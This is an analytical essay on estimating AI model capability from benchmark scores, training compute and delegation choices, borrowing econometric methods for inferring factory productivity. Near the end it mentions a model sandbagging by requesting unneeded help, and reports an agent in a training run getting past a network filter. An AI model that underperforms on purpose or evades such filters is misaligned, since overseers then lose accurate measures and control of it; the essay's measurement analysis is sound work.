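where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope α_b determines how quickly scores rise above that point. A model one unit above the difficulty should score 73% if the slope is 1 and 95% if it is 3. The slope is steep when a benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard.

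The researchers fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, choosing the values of C, D and α that minimized the squared prediction errors. Two models can be compared even if they weren't tested on the same benchmarks, as long as other models' scores link those benchmarks.

The scale has no natural zero or unit, because the predictions stay the same if 1 is added to every capability and difficulty, or if all of them are doubled and the slopes are halved. The researchers therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old benchmark, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 at high reasoning effort has 2.65. The leading models improved by about 0.55 a year. The ECI uses the same method with updated data and different units.

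### Capability plus condition

Suppose the conditions of testing shift model m by the same amount, h_m, on every benchmark. The equation becomes

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m + h_m − D_b))

A model with a capability of 2.5 that loses 0.5 to a tight token limit has the same predicted score on every benchmark as a model with a capability of 2.0 and no limit, so adding benchmarks won't separate the two. Only the sum of capability and the limit's effect, C + h, can be identified, and the fitted capability is an estimate of that sum.

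On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fit's predictions account for 81% of the variation on average. This is good evidence that one number per model summarises the scores well, but the figure would be just as high if much of that number reflected token limits and scaffolds.

The difficulty estimates absorb a shift that is the same for every model, but a shift that grows over time adds to the trend. The researchers found that progress sped up in April 2024, when the leading models' rate of improvement rose from 0.35 to 0.69 a year. Reasoning models appeared later that year, so part of the acceleration may reflect larger token budgets, but the fit can't show how much.

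Small shifts in C can become large when converted to another measure. In the fitted relationship, a model's time horizon is roughly proportional to e^(3.69C), so a shift of only 0.19 doubles the implied horizon. The fit accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, but this does not by itself confirm that C measures capability, because C and the horizon would also agree if the same kinds of constraint lowered both the benchmark scores and the horizon.

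Such shifts are likely in this data. Epoch ran five of the benchmarks itself with a consistent setup, but results from outside sources generally come from different scaffolds for different models. When a model had results from several settings, the researchers kept the highest, so heavily tested models had more chances at a good score.

### What the residuals can show

A residual is a model's actual score minus its predicted score. Residuals contain information about a condition whose effect varies by benchmark. For example, an evaluator might switch off web search for one model, which lowers its performance by the equivalent of 1 unit of capability on two of five benchmarks and doesn't affect the other three. If the benchmarks have equal slopes and the scores are near the middle of the curve, the fit lowers the model's estimated capability by about 0.4 units, the average of the five shifts.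 The residuals are then equivalent to about −0.6 units on the two affected benchmarks and +0.4 on the others. The model looks somewhat weak overall and unusually good at tasks that don't need search.

A model that is really specialised in this way would produce the same pattern. In Epoch's data, Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* treats this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code and Google DeepMind more for images. This seems likely, particularly because Epoch ran SWE-bench Verified itself, so differences between scaffolds probably don't explain the result. But the same scaffold can suit some companies' models better than others, as the GAIA experiment suggested.

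### Training compute as a proxy

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Its advantage as a proxy is that it doesn't depend on how anyone tests the model, whereas a token limit or a safety filter can lower a benchmark score.

The disadvantage is that developers keep learning to get more from the same compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* writes this as

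C = k ln(F) + b

where F is training compute, k is the return to compute and b is the quality of the training methods. The researchers estimated k within three families of Llama models, each trained with one recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Ten times as much compute therefore adds about 0.39 units of capability. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.30 a year, so 16 months of better methods were worth as much as a tenfold increase in compute.

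Training compute can rank two models in the wrong order. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and used about a fifth of the training compute. Based on compute alone, Grok 4 should be ahead by 0.27 units, but GPT-5's estimated capability is higher, at 2.65 compared with 2.51 for Grok 4.

The estimate of k rose from 0.168 within families to 0.22 with all models pooled. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the pooled estimate counts some of the improvement from methods as an effect of compute. This is the omitted-variable bias described earlier, with method quality as the omitted variable.

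Omitting a test condition can also distort estimates of progress in training methods. The fit gives C + h, so subtracting the effect of compute leaves b + h. If evaluators give newer models more tokens, the extra performance will look like better training methods. The estimated rise in b of 0.30 a year implies that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year. If larger token budgets accounted for 0.10 of that rise, the true figure would be about threefold. The sixfold estimate is already very uncertain, since the three Llama families give a range from 1 to 50.

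### Hidden abilities and model size

Parameter count is a cruder measure of scale than training compute. In his master's thesis, Kearns studied how parameter count relates to abilities estimated statistically from benchmark scores. He used the scores of 4,395 open models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks, which range from evaluating logical formulas to detecting sarcasm, and compared three kinds of model.

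Latent factor models, which are standard in research on intelligence and personality, treat each score as a weighted sum of a few hidden abilities plus a task-specific error. Observational scaling laws, which Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2024, compress the scores into a few components and use these to predict performance on other tasks. The compression does not account for task-specific error, so a confusing answer format can affect the ability estimates. Kearns's structured capabilities model keeps the error terms and lets each hidden ability depend on the logarithm of the parameter count.

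In the ordinary latent factor model, one of five factors accounted for 72% of the variation that the five explained together. Parameter count accounted for about 47% of the variation in that factor, and Kearns concludes that the factor is a proxy for scale. This is only partly convincing, since more than half of the factor's variation is unrelated to size.

No factor dominates in the structured model: the three largest account for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns presents this as an advantage of his approach. However, he also fitted a latent factor model without parameter count, after rescaling the scores to allow for an S-curve and for guessing. Its three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%. The S-curve therefore seems to have removed the dominant factor, and adding parameter count made almost no difference. The structured model's main factors are still closely related to size.

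The rescaled model without size fit the observed pattern of scores most closely, with an approximation error (RMSEA) of 0.062 against 0.068 for the structured model. But the structured model did better on AIC and BIC, which weigh a model's fit against its number of parameters.

Kearns then tested predictions on held-out tasks. He estimated abilities from 18 tasks, used the lowest 80% of scores on the 19th to learn how it depended on those abilities, and predicted the top 20%. This test is demanding because the models have to predict higher scores on that task than any they were fitted to.

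| Method | Mean squared error on the top 20% |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.16 |
| Observational scaling law | 1.47 |
| Parameter count alone | 3.56 |

The structured model beat the observational scaling law on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference in average error was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). About 70% of that difference comes from a single task, which involves working out when someone could have been at a particular place. The much larger error for parameter count alone is better evidence that model size is a poor substitute for scores on related tasks.

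All three methods also rely on scores from the leaderboard's software, which takes whichever answer letter a model gives the highest probability, so the model can't write out any reasoning first. Because this applied to all 4,395 models, the factors can't be used to measure how much better the models would have done if they had reasoned before answering.

### When the constraint also affects the outcome

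People often want a capability estimate to predict something else, such as how much useful work a model will do. If the prediction leaves out a constraint, capability can look more or less important for that outcome than it is.

The table below shows four models, one for each combination of a capability of 8 or 12 and a constraint that lowers the model's test score by 0 or 2 points. The test score is the proxy for capability, and it equals capability minus the constraint. The variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is 4 for capability and 1 for the constraint. Each point of capability actually adds 0.5 units of work.

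| Model | Capability | Constraint | Proxy | Work, if only the test is constrained | Work, if the job is constrained too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 12 | 2 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

In the first case, the constraint affects only the test. For example, the evaluator may have set a tight token limit that employers don't use. An analyst who fits a line to work and the proxy gets

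slope = covariance(proxy, work) / variance(proxy) = (0.5 × 4) / (4 + 1) = 0.4

The estimate is below the true value of 0.5 because some differences in test scores don't correspond to differences in the amount of work done. For example, Models 1 and 2 do the same amount of work, but their scores differ by 2 points.

In the second case, the employer has the same token limit, and each point of constraint also removes one unit of work. The covariance rises by 1, so

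slope = (0.5 × 4 + 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.6

A low score is a sign of a tight constraint as well as low capability, and the constraint harms work more, point for point, than low capability does. The analyst attributes all of the harm to low capability, so the estimate of capability's effect on work is too high.

As before, adding more models won't correct either estimate. Copying each row of the table a thousand times gives 4,000 models and the same slopes.

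More test runs don't reduce the error from a constraint either, although they do reduce random error. If luck had caused the proxy's error, with a variance of 1 in a single run, one run per model would also give a slope of 0.4. Averaging 100 runs would reduce the variance to 0.01 and raise the slope to 2/4.01, or almost 0.5. A token limit is the same in all 100 runs, so averaging them leaves the variance of the error it causes at 1.

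The standard correction for ordinary error is to divide the slope by the share of the proxy's variance that comes from the quantity of interest. That share is 0.8 here. The correction turns 0.4 into the correct answer of 0.5 in the first case, but in the second case it turns 0.6 into 0.75 and makes the error worse.

The analyst therefore needs to know how the constraint affects the outcome. If each point of constraint removes c units of work and each point of capability adds β, the slope is (4β + c)/5. A slope of 0.6 could mean that β is 0.5 and c is 1, that both are 0.6, or that β is 0.75 and c is 0. If capability, constraint and noise all follow bell curves, the analyst cannot distinguish these cases even with unlimited data on the proxy and work, because a different amount of noise in the work can offset any other difference.

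The slope equals β only when c = β, that is, when a point of constraint reduces the work done by exactly as much as a point of lost capability. The proxy then measures what matters for the job, which is capability after the constraint. This is a reason to test models under the conditions in which people will use them, if the aim is to predict their usefulness.

These results assume that capability and constraint are independent. They also apply when the proxy is a choice, such as how difficult a task a firm gives a model.

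### The top 2% of models

Another approach is to estimate the best performance among models of a given kind, rather than the typical performance. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates this as a function of training compute. For each of six benchmarks, it fits an S-curve meant to have 98% of models below it at every level of compute (the 0.98 quantile). The fitting method penalises a model above the curve about 49 times as heavily as a model the same distance below it, which keeps the curve near the top of the scores.

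They chose a quantile rather than the maximum because a single strange result can determine the maximum. One small model on the leaderboard, whose name begins with "Benchmaxx", scored 83% on BIG-Bench Hard, while the next best model built on the same base scored 36%. The maximum also tends to rise as people submit more models, even if the models are no better.

The data covered about 5,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and 2,400 others that Zhang and colleagues tested with the same software. At 10^24 FLOP, the curves give 83% on IFEval (a test of following instructions), 70% on BIG-Bench Hard and 54% on hard mathematics problems.

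To check the curves, Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard models into four periods, fitted a curve to each of the first three, and counted how many models in the next period fell below it. On four benchmarks, the share was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. But this check can expose only a curve that is too low, because a curve set too high for any model to reach would have 100% of models below it and miss the target by only 2 points. They also report the fitting penalty on later models, which counts against a high curve, but only lightly.

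The curve for mathematics kept moving up. In a separate fit by model size, the estimated 98th percentile score for models with 13 billion parameters on the mathematics problems rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. The 54% figure combines all the periods, so it is probably well below what a developer could now achieve with 10^24 FLOP.

A high quantile is useful here because it can stay nearly unchanged when a constraint lowers only some models' scores. For example, a large group of models with equal training compute might have scores spread evenly between 40% and 60% without the constraint, which then lowers the scores of a random subset by 20 points.

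| Share of models constrained | Average score | 98th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 | 59.6 |
| 30% | 44.0 | 59.4 |
| 90% | 32.0 | 56.0 |
| 99% | 30.2 | 39.8 |
| All | 30.0 | 39.6 |

Even when the constraint affects nine models in ten, the 98th percentile falls by less than 4 points, because the unconstrained tenth still includes enough strong models to show what is possible. Once fewer than 2% of the models are unconstrained, this estimate drops by about 20 points. It cannot correct for a constraint that affects every model.

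The Open LLM Leaderboard is probably an example. Its software prevents models from writing out their reasoning on BIG-Bench Hard, so the 70% figure is an estimate of the best models' performance without written reasoning. The check on later models couldn't have revealed this, because Zhang and colleagues ran those models through the same software. The two benchmarks whose curves moved most, mathematics and IFEval, are the only two that require a written answer. The other four are multiple-choice, and their curves may have been stable partly because that format limits what any model could show, though the study doesn't test this.

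Constraints that mostly affect strong models also cause trouble. If the constraint in the example applied only to the top tenth, the 98th percentile would fall to 57.6, a larger drop than when it applied to a random 30%.

A high quantile also gives no protection against inflated scores. Suppose 5% of the models had seen the test questions in training and gained 20 points. The average would rise by only 1 point, but the 98th percentile would rise from 59.6 to 72, because the inflated scores would fill the top of the distribution.

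Compute may also predict the capability of frontier models less well than these curves suggest. Zhang and colleagues examined public results that included many closed models. They found that more compute went with higher scores on GPQA Diamond, but found no such pattern on two sets of mathematics problems.

### The best of many noisy results

The upward bias from reporting only a model's best run also arises when an evaluator picks the best of several models. If 21 models each have a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, and an evaluator gives each model ten tries, the top scorer will have about 7.9 correct answers on average. The evaluator will then estimate that model's success rate at about 79%, even though its true rate is 50%.

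Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) analysed this bias in *The Capability Frontier* for systems that send each question to whichever model is best at it. The bias grows with the number of models and shrinks as each model gets more tries, eventually in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of tries if the models' errors are independent. With 1,000 tries per model, the winner in the example would still appear to succeed about 53% of the time. A simple remedy is to choose the winner using half of the tries and estimate its success rate from the other half, which gives 50% on average.

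Fowler and colleagues gave 21 models ten tries at each question in 16 benchmarks. They estimated how accurate the answers would be if each question went to the model most likely to get it right. To correct the bias, they plotted how the estimate fell as the number of tries rose, and extrapolated the curve. The correction lowered the average accuracy only from 89.4% to 88.8%, but the difference was 4.5 points on BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark. The bias is much smaller than in the 50% example because most models nearly always or nearly never get a particular question right. The correction is uncertain because, in the researchers' simulations, the bias followed a simple curve only after about 50 tries, so with ten they had to use a more flexible one.

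The paper's subtitle claims that benchmarks "miss 82% of model performance", but the 82% is an average reduction in the error rate. The best single model on each benchmark scored 82.4% on average, and the combined system scored 95.2%. The benchmarks therefore missed about 13 percentage points, or roughly 13% of the combined system's score.

Averaging the error reductions also gives a lot of weight to benchmarks that were nearly solved. On one set of Python problems, accuracy rose from 97.4% to 100%, which counts as a 100% reduction in errors. On Terminal-Bench, accuracy rose far more, from 40.8% to 74.2%, but this counts as only a 56% reduction.

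The combined system also rests on very generous assumptions. All 21 models answer every question ten times, and a free and perfect judge picks out a correct answer if any of the 210 is right. This gave a score of 100% on GPQA Diamond, where each question has four options. But ten random guesses would include the right option 94% of the time, and 210 would almost never miss it, so the perfect score is no evidence that the models understand the science.

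By the paper's own figures, the combined system behind the 82% result cost an average of $9.34, about 55 times the $0.17 for the best single model, before paying for a judge. The abstract nevertheless presents the result as a comparison at matched cost. That description is more defensible for the paper's other main result, a 54% reduction in errors from choosing the right model for each question in advance. That system appears to cost about half as much as the best single model, but only if knowing which model to choose is free.

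Like a score with oracle feedback, the 95.2% is most relevant to someone who can reliably check answers. For that person, it is a rough upper estimate of what the 21 models can do together, but it is very weak evidence of what any one of them can do alone.

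## Inferring capability from choices by inverting a policy

Like test scores, a company's choices about how to use a model are evidence of the model's ability. If a company lets a model run a long project with little supervision, it presumably believes the model can do it. Economists have used similar reasoning since the 1990s to estimate how productive firms are. They assume that a firm follows a policy, which is a rule for making choices based on what it knows. They then work back from the firm's choice to the productivity that would have led to it. Their work shows the assumptions behind this inference and how it fails when the analysis omits a constraint.

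### What the manager knows and the analyst doesn't

Suppose an economist has yearly records from many factories and wants to separate each factory's productivity from the effect of its workers and machines. A common starting point is

y_t = β₀ + β_k k_t + β_l l_t + ω_t + ε_t

Here y is output, k is capital (machines and buildings) and l is labour, all in logarithms, and t is the year. If β_l is 0.6, 1% more labour adds about 0.6% to output. ω is the productivity that the manager knows about when making decisions, which might reflect good management or fertile soil. ε includes everything the manager could not foresee, such as a breakdown, and errors in the records.

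The economist sees y, k and l, but not ω. This matters because a manager who knows that a factory is productive will usually hire more people. Suppose that a factory with 10% higher productivity hires 10% more workers, and that labour differs for no other reason among factories with the same capital. The more productive factory then produces about 16% more, with 6% from the extra workers and 10% from productivity. An economist who fits a line to output and labour will get a β_l of 1.6 instead of 0.6. This is omitted-variable bias again, with productivity as the omitted variable.

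Comparing each factory only with itself in other years removes differences in productivity that never change, but not those that do.

### Working back from investment

Pakes and Olley (1996), in *The Dynamics of Productivity in the Telecommunications Equipment Industry*, which economists usually cite as Olley and Pakes, turned the problem into a solution. If a firm's choices respond to its productivity, they also contain information about it. The choice they used was investment:

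i_t = f_t(k_t, ω_t)

If a more productive factory always invests more than a less productive one with the same capital, only one value of ω can explain each level of investment. The economist can therefore invert the policy:

ω_t = f_t⁻¹(k_t, i_t)

More productive factories should invest more because productivity tends to last. The method assumes a law of motion,

ω_t = g(ω_{t−1}) + ξ_t

where g gives the productivity that the manager expects after seeing last year's, and ξ is the surprise. New machines take time to arrive, so they are worth more to a manager who expects the factory to be productive next year.

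Nobody needs to know the exact form of f, which depends on managers' plans for years ahead. The estimation has two steps. In step one, the economist substitutes the inverted policy into the output equation:

y_t = β_l l_t + Φ_t(k_t, i_t) + ε_t

where Φ_t = β₀ + β_k k_t + ω_t. A flexible curve, such as a polynomial in capital and investment, stands in for Φ. In effect, the economist compares factories that have the same capital and investment, and therefore the same productivity, so any remaining link between labour and output is due to labour.

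The second step separates capital's contribution from productivity. The economist tries a value of β_k, subtracts β_k k from Φ to get each factory's productivity (up to a constant), and finds the part that last year's productivity doesn't predict, which is the surprise, ξ. The firm settled this year's capital last year, before the surprise, so capital and the surprise should be uncorrelated. If the trial value is too low, some of capital's contribution gets counted as productivity, and factories with more capital will usually seem to have had better surprises. The economist keeps the value that removes the correlation.

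Pakes and Olley found that this gave markedly different and more plausible estimates than traditional methods. They also found that productivity in the industry grew faster after deregulation, mainly because capital moved to more productive plants.

### Why later methods use materials

Many factories invest nothing in a given year, including more than half of the Chilean manufacturing plants in the sample Levinsohn and Petrin used in *Estimating Production Functions Using Inputs to Control for Unobservables* (2003). Levinsohn and Petrin therefore inverted the demand for materials or electricity, which nearly every plant uses every year. Firms can also adjust materials more easily than machines, so materials may respond more fully to a change in productivity.

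Ackerberg, Caves and Frazer (2015), in *Identification Properties of Recent Production Function Estimators*, found a problem with the first step of both methods. Suppose the number of workers, like the amount of materials, depends only on capital and productivity. Two factories with the same capital and materials must then have the same productivity and the same number of workers, so the data can't show how much output an extra worker adds. Real data will still yield an estimate, but it is reliable only in special cases, such as when workers call in sick at random after the firm has ordered its materials.

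Ackerberg and colleagues instead invert the demand for materials given labour as well as capital. Their first step only removes ε from output, and their second estimates the effects of labour and capital together.

The three methods can cope with different kinds of hidden variation. Suppose some factories face lasting differences in costs that the economist doesn't observe.

| Method | Choice it inverts | Copes with hidden, lasting differences in the cost of |
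|---|---|---|
| Pakes and Olley | Investment | Nothing |
| Levinsohn and Petrin | Materials | Capital |
| Ackerberg and colleagues | Materials, given labour | Capital and labour |

For example, the owner of a factory with low wages expects them to stay low, so he invests more than the factory's productivity alone would justify. He also hires more people, who use more materials. But once the economist controls for the number of workers, the wage has no effect on materials. No method in the table corrects for a hidden difference in the price of materials.

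### The two premises

Two assumptions make the inversion possible. Productivity must be the only unobserved variable that affects the choice, and the choice must strictly increase with productivity.

A financing limit violates the assumption that only one hidden variable affects how much a factory invests. Suppose two factories are equally productive, but a bank refuses to lend to one of them. That factory invests less, and an economist who doesn't know about the refusal will conclude that it is less productive.

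Differences in demand between factories cause the same problem. A factory whose product becomes fashionable buys more materials even if its productivity hasn't changed. A boom that affects every factory equally doesn't cause this problem, because the economist can fit a separate curve for each year. Doraszelski and Li (2025), in *Production Function Estimation without Invertibility*, add that firms with few competitors also respond to their rivals' productivity, and the data often leave out some or all of the rivals.

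Zero investment violates the other premise. Even if productivity is the only hidden variable, every factory below some level of productivity may invest nothing, so zero investment could indicate any productivity below that level. The economist can discard these observations, but doing so loses much of the data. Ackerberg and colleagues warn that choices may also bunch at values other than zero, which is a bigger problem.

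These violations seem to be common. Doraszelski and Li tested invertibility on data from Spanish manufacturing firms and US manufacturing industries and strongly rejected it in both.

### Productivity minus a constraint

A simple policy shows how large the error can be. Let

d = ω − c

where d is the choice, ω is productivity and c is a hidden constraint, all measured from their averages. The variance is 4 for productivity and 1 for the constraint. An economist who forgets the constraint will assume that ω equals d. The best linear guess instead multiplies d by

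covariance(ω, d) / variance(d) = (4 − s) / (5 − 2s)

where s is the covariance between productivity and the constraint.

| Covariance, s | Best multiplier | Mean squared error of best guess | Mean squared error if ω is assumed to equal d |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 (less productive firms are more constrained) | 0.69 | 0.22 | 1 |
| 0 (unrelated) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 1.5 (more productive firms are more constrained) | 1.25 | 0.88 | 1 |

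If a firm's choice is 2 units above average, the best guess of its productivity is about 1.4, 1.6 or 2.5 units above average, depending on the row. Using the choice itself as the estimate would exaggerate the differences between firms in the first two cases and understate them in the third. The last column is always 1 because the error, ω − d, is the constraint.

The middle row is ordinary proxy error from the previous section. The choice is most informative when the constraint mainly affects less productive firms, because low productivity and the constraint then push the choice in the same direction. But the economist needs to know the covariance to use the right multiplier, and can't learn it from choices alone. For example, if the choices have a variance of 5, productivity could have a variance of 4 and an unrelated constraint a variance of 1, or productivity could have a variance of 5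 with no constraint at all.

### A choice that hits a limit

A constraint can also cap the choice. Suppose a firm would like to choose twice its productivity but may not go above 10. If its productivity is 3, it chooses 6, and the economist can invert that choice to recover the 3 exactly. A firm with a productivity of 5 chooses 10, and so does a firm with a productivity of 8, which would choose 16 without the cap. The economist can't tell these two firms apart from their choices.

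An economist who ignores the cap will infer a productivity of 5 for both firms. If productivity is spread evenly between 0 and 10, half of all firms are at the cap. Their average productivity is 7.5, but the inversion assigns each of them 5, so the estimated average for all firms is 3.75 instead of 5. An observation at the cap gives only a lower bound, as does an attempt that runs out of tokens.

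A cap that every firm shares is easy to spot, because many firms choose the same value. But if each firm has its own hidden cap, a choice of 8 could come from an unconstrained firm with a productivity of 4 or from a capped firm with any higher productivity. The economist can then no longer infer a firm's exact productivity from any choice.

According to Levinsohn and Petrin, when investment is capped, any productivity above the level where the cap starts to bind remains in the error term of the first step of the estimation. Firms with more of this hidden productivity also tend to hire more workers, so the economist credits labour with output that is due to productivity.

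### How the error reaches step two

Doraszelski and Li worked out what happens later in the procedure when the inversion is imperfect. Let h_t stand for β₀ + β_k k_t + β_l l_t, the part of output that comes from inputs, and let x_t stand for everything the economist uses in step one to predict output. Suppose the economist inverts materials and uses labour in step one, as Ackerberg and colleagues recommend. The prediction is

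E[y_t | x_t] = h_t + E[ω_t | x_t] = h_t + ω_t − ζ_t

where ζ_t = ω_t − E[ω_t | x_t] is the prediction error. If the inversion works, x reveals productivity exactly and ζ is zero. If two firms with different productivity have the same x, ζ is positive for the more productive one and negative for the other.

Step two needs last year's productivity, which the economist gets by subtracting h_{t−1} from last year's prediction. The result is ω_{t−1} − ζ_{t−1} instead of ω_{t−1}. In the simple case where g(ω) = ρω, this year's output minus the contribution of inputs is

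y_t − h_t = ρω_{t−1} + ξ_t + ε_t

and subtracting the expected productivity, ρ(ω_{t−1} − ζ_{t−1}), leaves

ξ_t + ε_t + ρζ_{t−1}

The economist treats all of this as surprise and looks for coefficients that make it uncorrelated with this year's capital. But the manager chose this year's capital last year, knowing the true ω_{t−1}, so capital may be correlated with ζ_{t−1}, the part of last year's productivity that the economist missed. If it is, even the true coefficients leave a correlation, and the economist will choose the wrong ones. Last year's inputs don't have this problem, because step one used them, and its prediction error averages zero for any values of those inputs.

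For example, suppose two factories had identical records last year but productivities of 6 and 4. The more productive one bought no more materials than the other because of a temporary drop in demand. Step one gives both a productivity of 5, so ζ is +1 for the more productive factory and −1 for the other. With ρ = 0.8, the economist expects both to have a productivity of 4 this year, but the correct expectations are 4.8 and 3.2. On average, this leaves unexplained output of 0.8 for the more productive factory and −0.8 for the other. If the manager of the more productive factory expected demand to recover and ordered extra machines, the factory with more capital will also have more unexplained output, and the economist will overestimate capital's effect on output.

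The estimate can also understate capital's contribution to output. If the more productive factory bought few materials because it couldn't borrow, it may have ordered fewer machines as well.

In this linear case, inverting investment avoids the problem with capital, because step one used last year's capital and investment, which together determine this year's capital. But any productivity that isn't reflected in investment still biases the labour estimate in step one, as it does under a cap.

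### Credit limits in small Canadian firms

Most data on firms don't record whether a bank turned a firm down. Cao and Leung (2019), in *Credit Constraints and Productivity of SMEs*, used a 2011 survey of small and medium-sized Canadian firms that recorded whether they had sought outside finance and what they had received. They classed about 23% of the firms as likely or most likely to be constrained. The "most likely" category included firms that needed money but hadn't asked for it.

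They then estimated productivity with a version of Ackerberg and colleagues' method, first with neither debt nor credit constraints in the inverted policy, then with debt, and then with both.

| What the inverted policy includes | All firms | Unlikely to be constrained | Most likely to be constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither debt nor constraint | 6.37 | 6.49 | 6.21 |
| Debt only | 6.25 | 6.36 | 6.10 |
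| Debt and constraint | 6.14 | 6.24 | 5.99 |

Cao and Leung conclude that leaving out credit constraints and outside finance makes estimated productivity about 4% too high. Roughly half the correction comes from adding debt, which can affect a firm's choices even when no constraint binds.

The bias is upward even though a firm that can't borrow invests less and should look less productive. These methods use a firm's choice only to estimate the effects of labour and capital, then subtract those effects from its output to get the final productivity estimate. Leaving out the constraint made both effects look too small, so more output was left over to count as productivity. The same coefficients apply to every firm, so the gap between the least and most constrained firms hardly changed (0.28 before the correction and 0.25 after it).

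The 4% figure is quite uncertain. The labour coefficient rose only from 0.652 to 0.664 and the capital coefficient from 0.054 to 0.059, changes much smaller than the estimates' standard errors. Cao and Leung had survey answers for only one year, so they had to predict constraints in other years from firms' size, debt, cash flow and similar information. They note that the true bias could be larger, because a firm that expected a refusal and so asked for little money counts as unconstrained if it got what it asked for.

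Even after the correction, the firms most likely to be constrained had a median productivity 19% below that of unconstrained firms. This resembles the top row of the covariance table, where less productive firms are more constrained. But banks may have refused some firms because they were unproductive, and the data can't fully separate that from a fault in the credit market.

Other changes in method can matter much more. *Production function estimation using subjective expectations data* (Norris Keiller, de Paula and Van Reenen, 2026) infers productivity using managers' forecasts of next year's output and inputs instead of purchases of materials. In UK electronics manufacturing, it attributes 64% of the variation in productivity to lasting differences between firms, compared with about 43% under the method of Ackerberg and colleagues. In restaurants, the figures are 52% and 33%. Restaurants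 revise their purchases of materials a great deal during the year, so those purchases may be a poor guide to productivity. The forecasts could be wrong too, so the comparison doesn't prove which figures are right, but it shows that the estimated split between lasting productivity and luck depends heavily on the evidence used to infer productivity.

Productivity estimates also depend on the definition of output. *On the Identification of Production Functions* (Gandhi, Navarro and Rivers, 2011) found that Chilean manufacturers at the 90th percentile of productivity were about nine times as productive as those at the 10th when it subtracted materials from output, but only about twice as productive when it treated materials as an input.

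### From factories to AI models

Economists designed these methods for firms, and they are not an established way to measure AI models' capability. As an illustration, the roles might correspond as follows.

| Role | Factory | Work given to a model | Work the model is already doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | Manager | Staff or customers | The model |
| What they choose | Investment or materials | Which tasks to delegate | When to stop, check or ask for help |
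| What is hidden | Productivity | The model's capability | The model's capability |
| What else affects the choice | Credit, demand, prices | Supervision rules, price, habit, trust | Token limits, refusal training, instructions |

Tokens are probably the closest equivalent to materials. If a provider privately gives one customer a large discount, that customer may use many more tokens than others, and an analyst who sees only the token counts may conclude that the model works better for that customer. None of the three methods can handle this kind of hidden difference in the price of materials.

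The comparison is imperfect because the economists assume that the manager knows the factory's productivity. Staff who use a new model have to find out what it can do, so their choices reflect what they believe about it. Delegation may rise for months after a release because people are slowly discovering an ability that the model had from the start. It may also rise because people trust the model too much until they find its mistakes.

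The economists also observe output, whereas reports on AI use often give only the choice. In the Canadian study, a hidden constraint affected each firm's estimate only through the coefficients for labour and capital. If the only evidence is how much work people gave a model, any change in the constraint shifts the capability estimate by the same amount, as in the equation d = ω − c.

There are also far fewer AI developers than factories. Levinsohn and Petrin had data on 6,665 Chilean plants and could assume that plants in the same industry followed a common policy. AI developers probably don't share a policy, because they have different security rules, customers and attitudes to risk, and there are too few of them to estimate a separate curve for each.

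If a model asks for help on hard tasks and finishes easy ones alone, its requests may indicate where its ability runs out. This inference works only if the model can judge its own ability and its policy stays the same. A factory manager has little reason to buy fewer materials just to mislead an economist, but a model may sandbag by asking for help it doesn't need. An analyst who inverts its choices will then underestimate its ability.

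### Anthropic's 26%

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. This increase does not necessarily measure how much more capable Claude became in those six months.

Suppose staff follow a simple policy of letting Claude lead any task whose difficulty is below d, where d is Claude's capability minus a constraint that includes review rules, cost and distrust. If the difficulty of the company's tasks follows a bell curve, d has to rise by about 1.7 standard deviations of task difficulty for the share of tasks Claude leads to rise from 1% to 26%. The share would reach 26% whether capability rose by the full 1.7, or rose by 1.0 while looser rules and growing trust reduced the constraint by 0.7.

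The share is not proportional to ability either. Under the same assumptions, another rise of 1.7 in d would take the share from 26% to about 85%. The estimated rise also depends on the starting share. If the share in February was 0.1% instead of 1%, d must have risen by 2.4 instead of 1.7. As with zero investment, large differences in ability can produce almost identical choices when the share is near zero, so Claude may have been improving for a long time before February without a noticeable change in the share.

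The choice itself is also somewhat uncertain, because Anthropic used its own models to rate who led the work. Ackerberg and colleagues point out that errors in measured materials violate the assumption that there is only one hidden variable, and errors in these ratings would violate it too.

Some of the rise probably reflects ability. Anthropic released stronger models during those months, and its researchers would presumably have stopped handing over work if the results had been poor. But an analyst can't tell from the figure how large the gain was. Estimating that would require knowing at least how much useful research the company produced, how much staff time and compute it used, and how its rules on delegation changed.

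### When use falls and ability doesn't

A pause could cause the opposite error. In September 2026, OpenAI said it would pause training, evaluation and tool-using work for its most capable models after an agent in a training run got past a network filter. A pause like this can sharply reduce how much work the models do without changing what they can do. An analyst who inferred capability from use would wrongly conclude that it had collapsed, and then that it had risen just as sharply when work resumed. During a complete pause, the developer's choice is the same at every level of capability, so it provides no information about capability.

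Less drastic restrictions can also mislead, because developers often restrict a model more tightly when it becomes more capable. That is the bottom row of the covariance table, where taking choices at face value understates the differences. A stronger version of the same pattern can reverse the relationship. Suppose capability still has a variance of 4, but the constraint has a variance of 9 and their covariance is 5. The best multiplier is then

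(4 − 5) / (4 + 9 − 2 × 5) = −1/3

On average, the constraint now tightens by 1.25 units for each extra unit of capability, so the most capable models are used least. An analyst who inferred the models' capability ranking from how much they are used would tend to get the order backwards.

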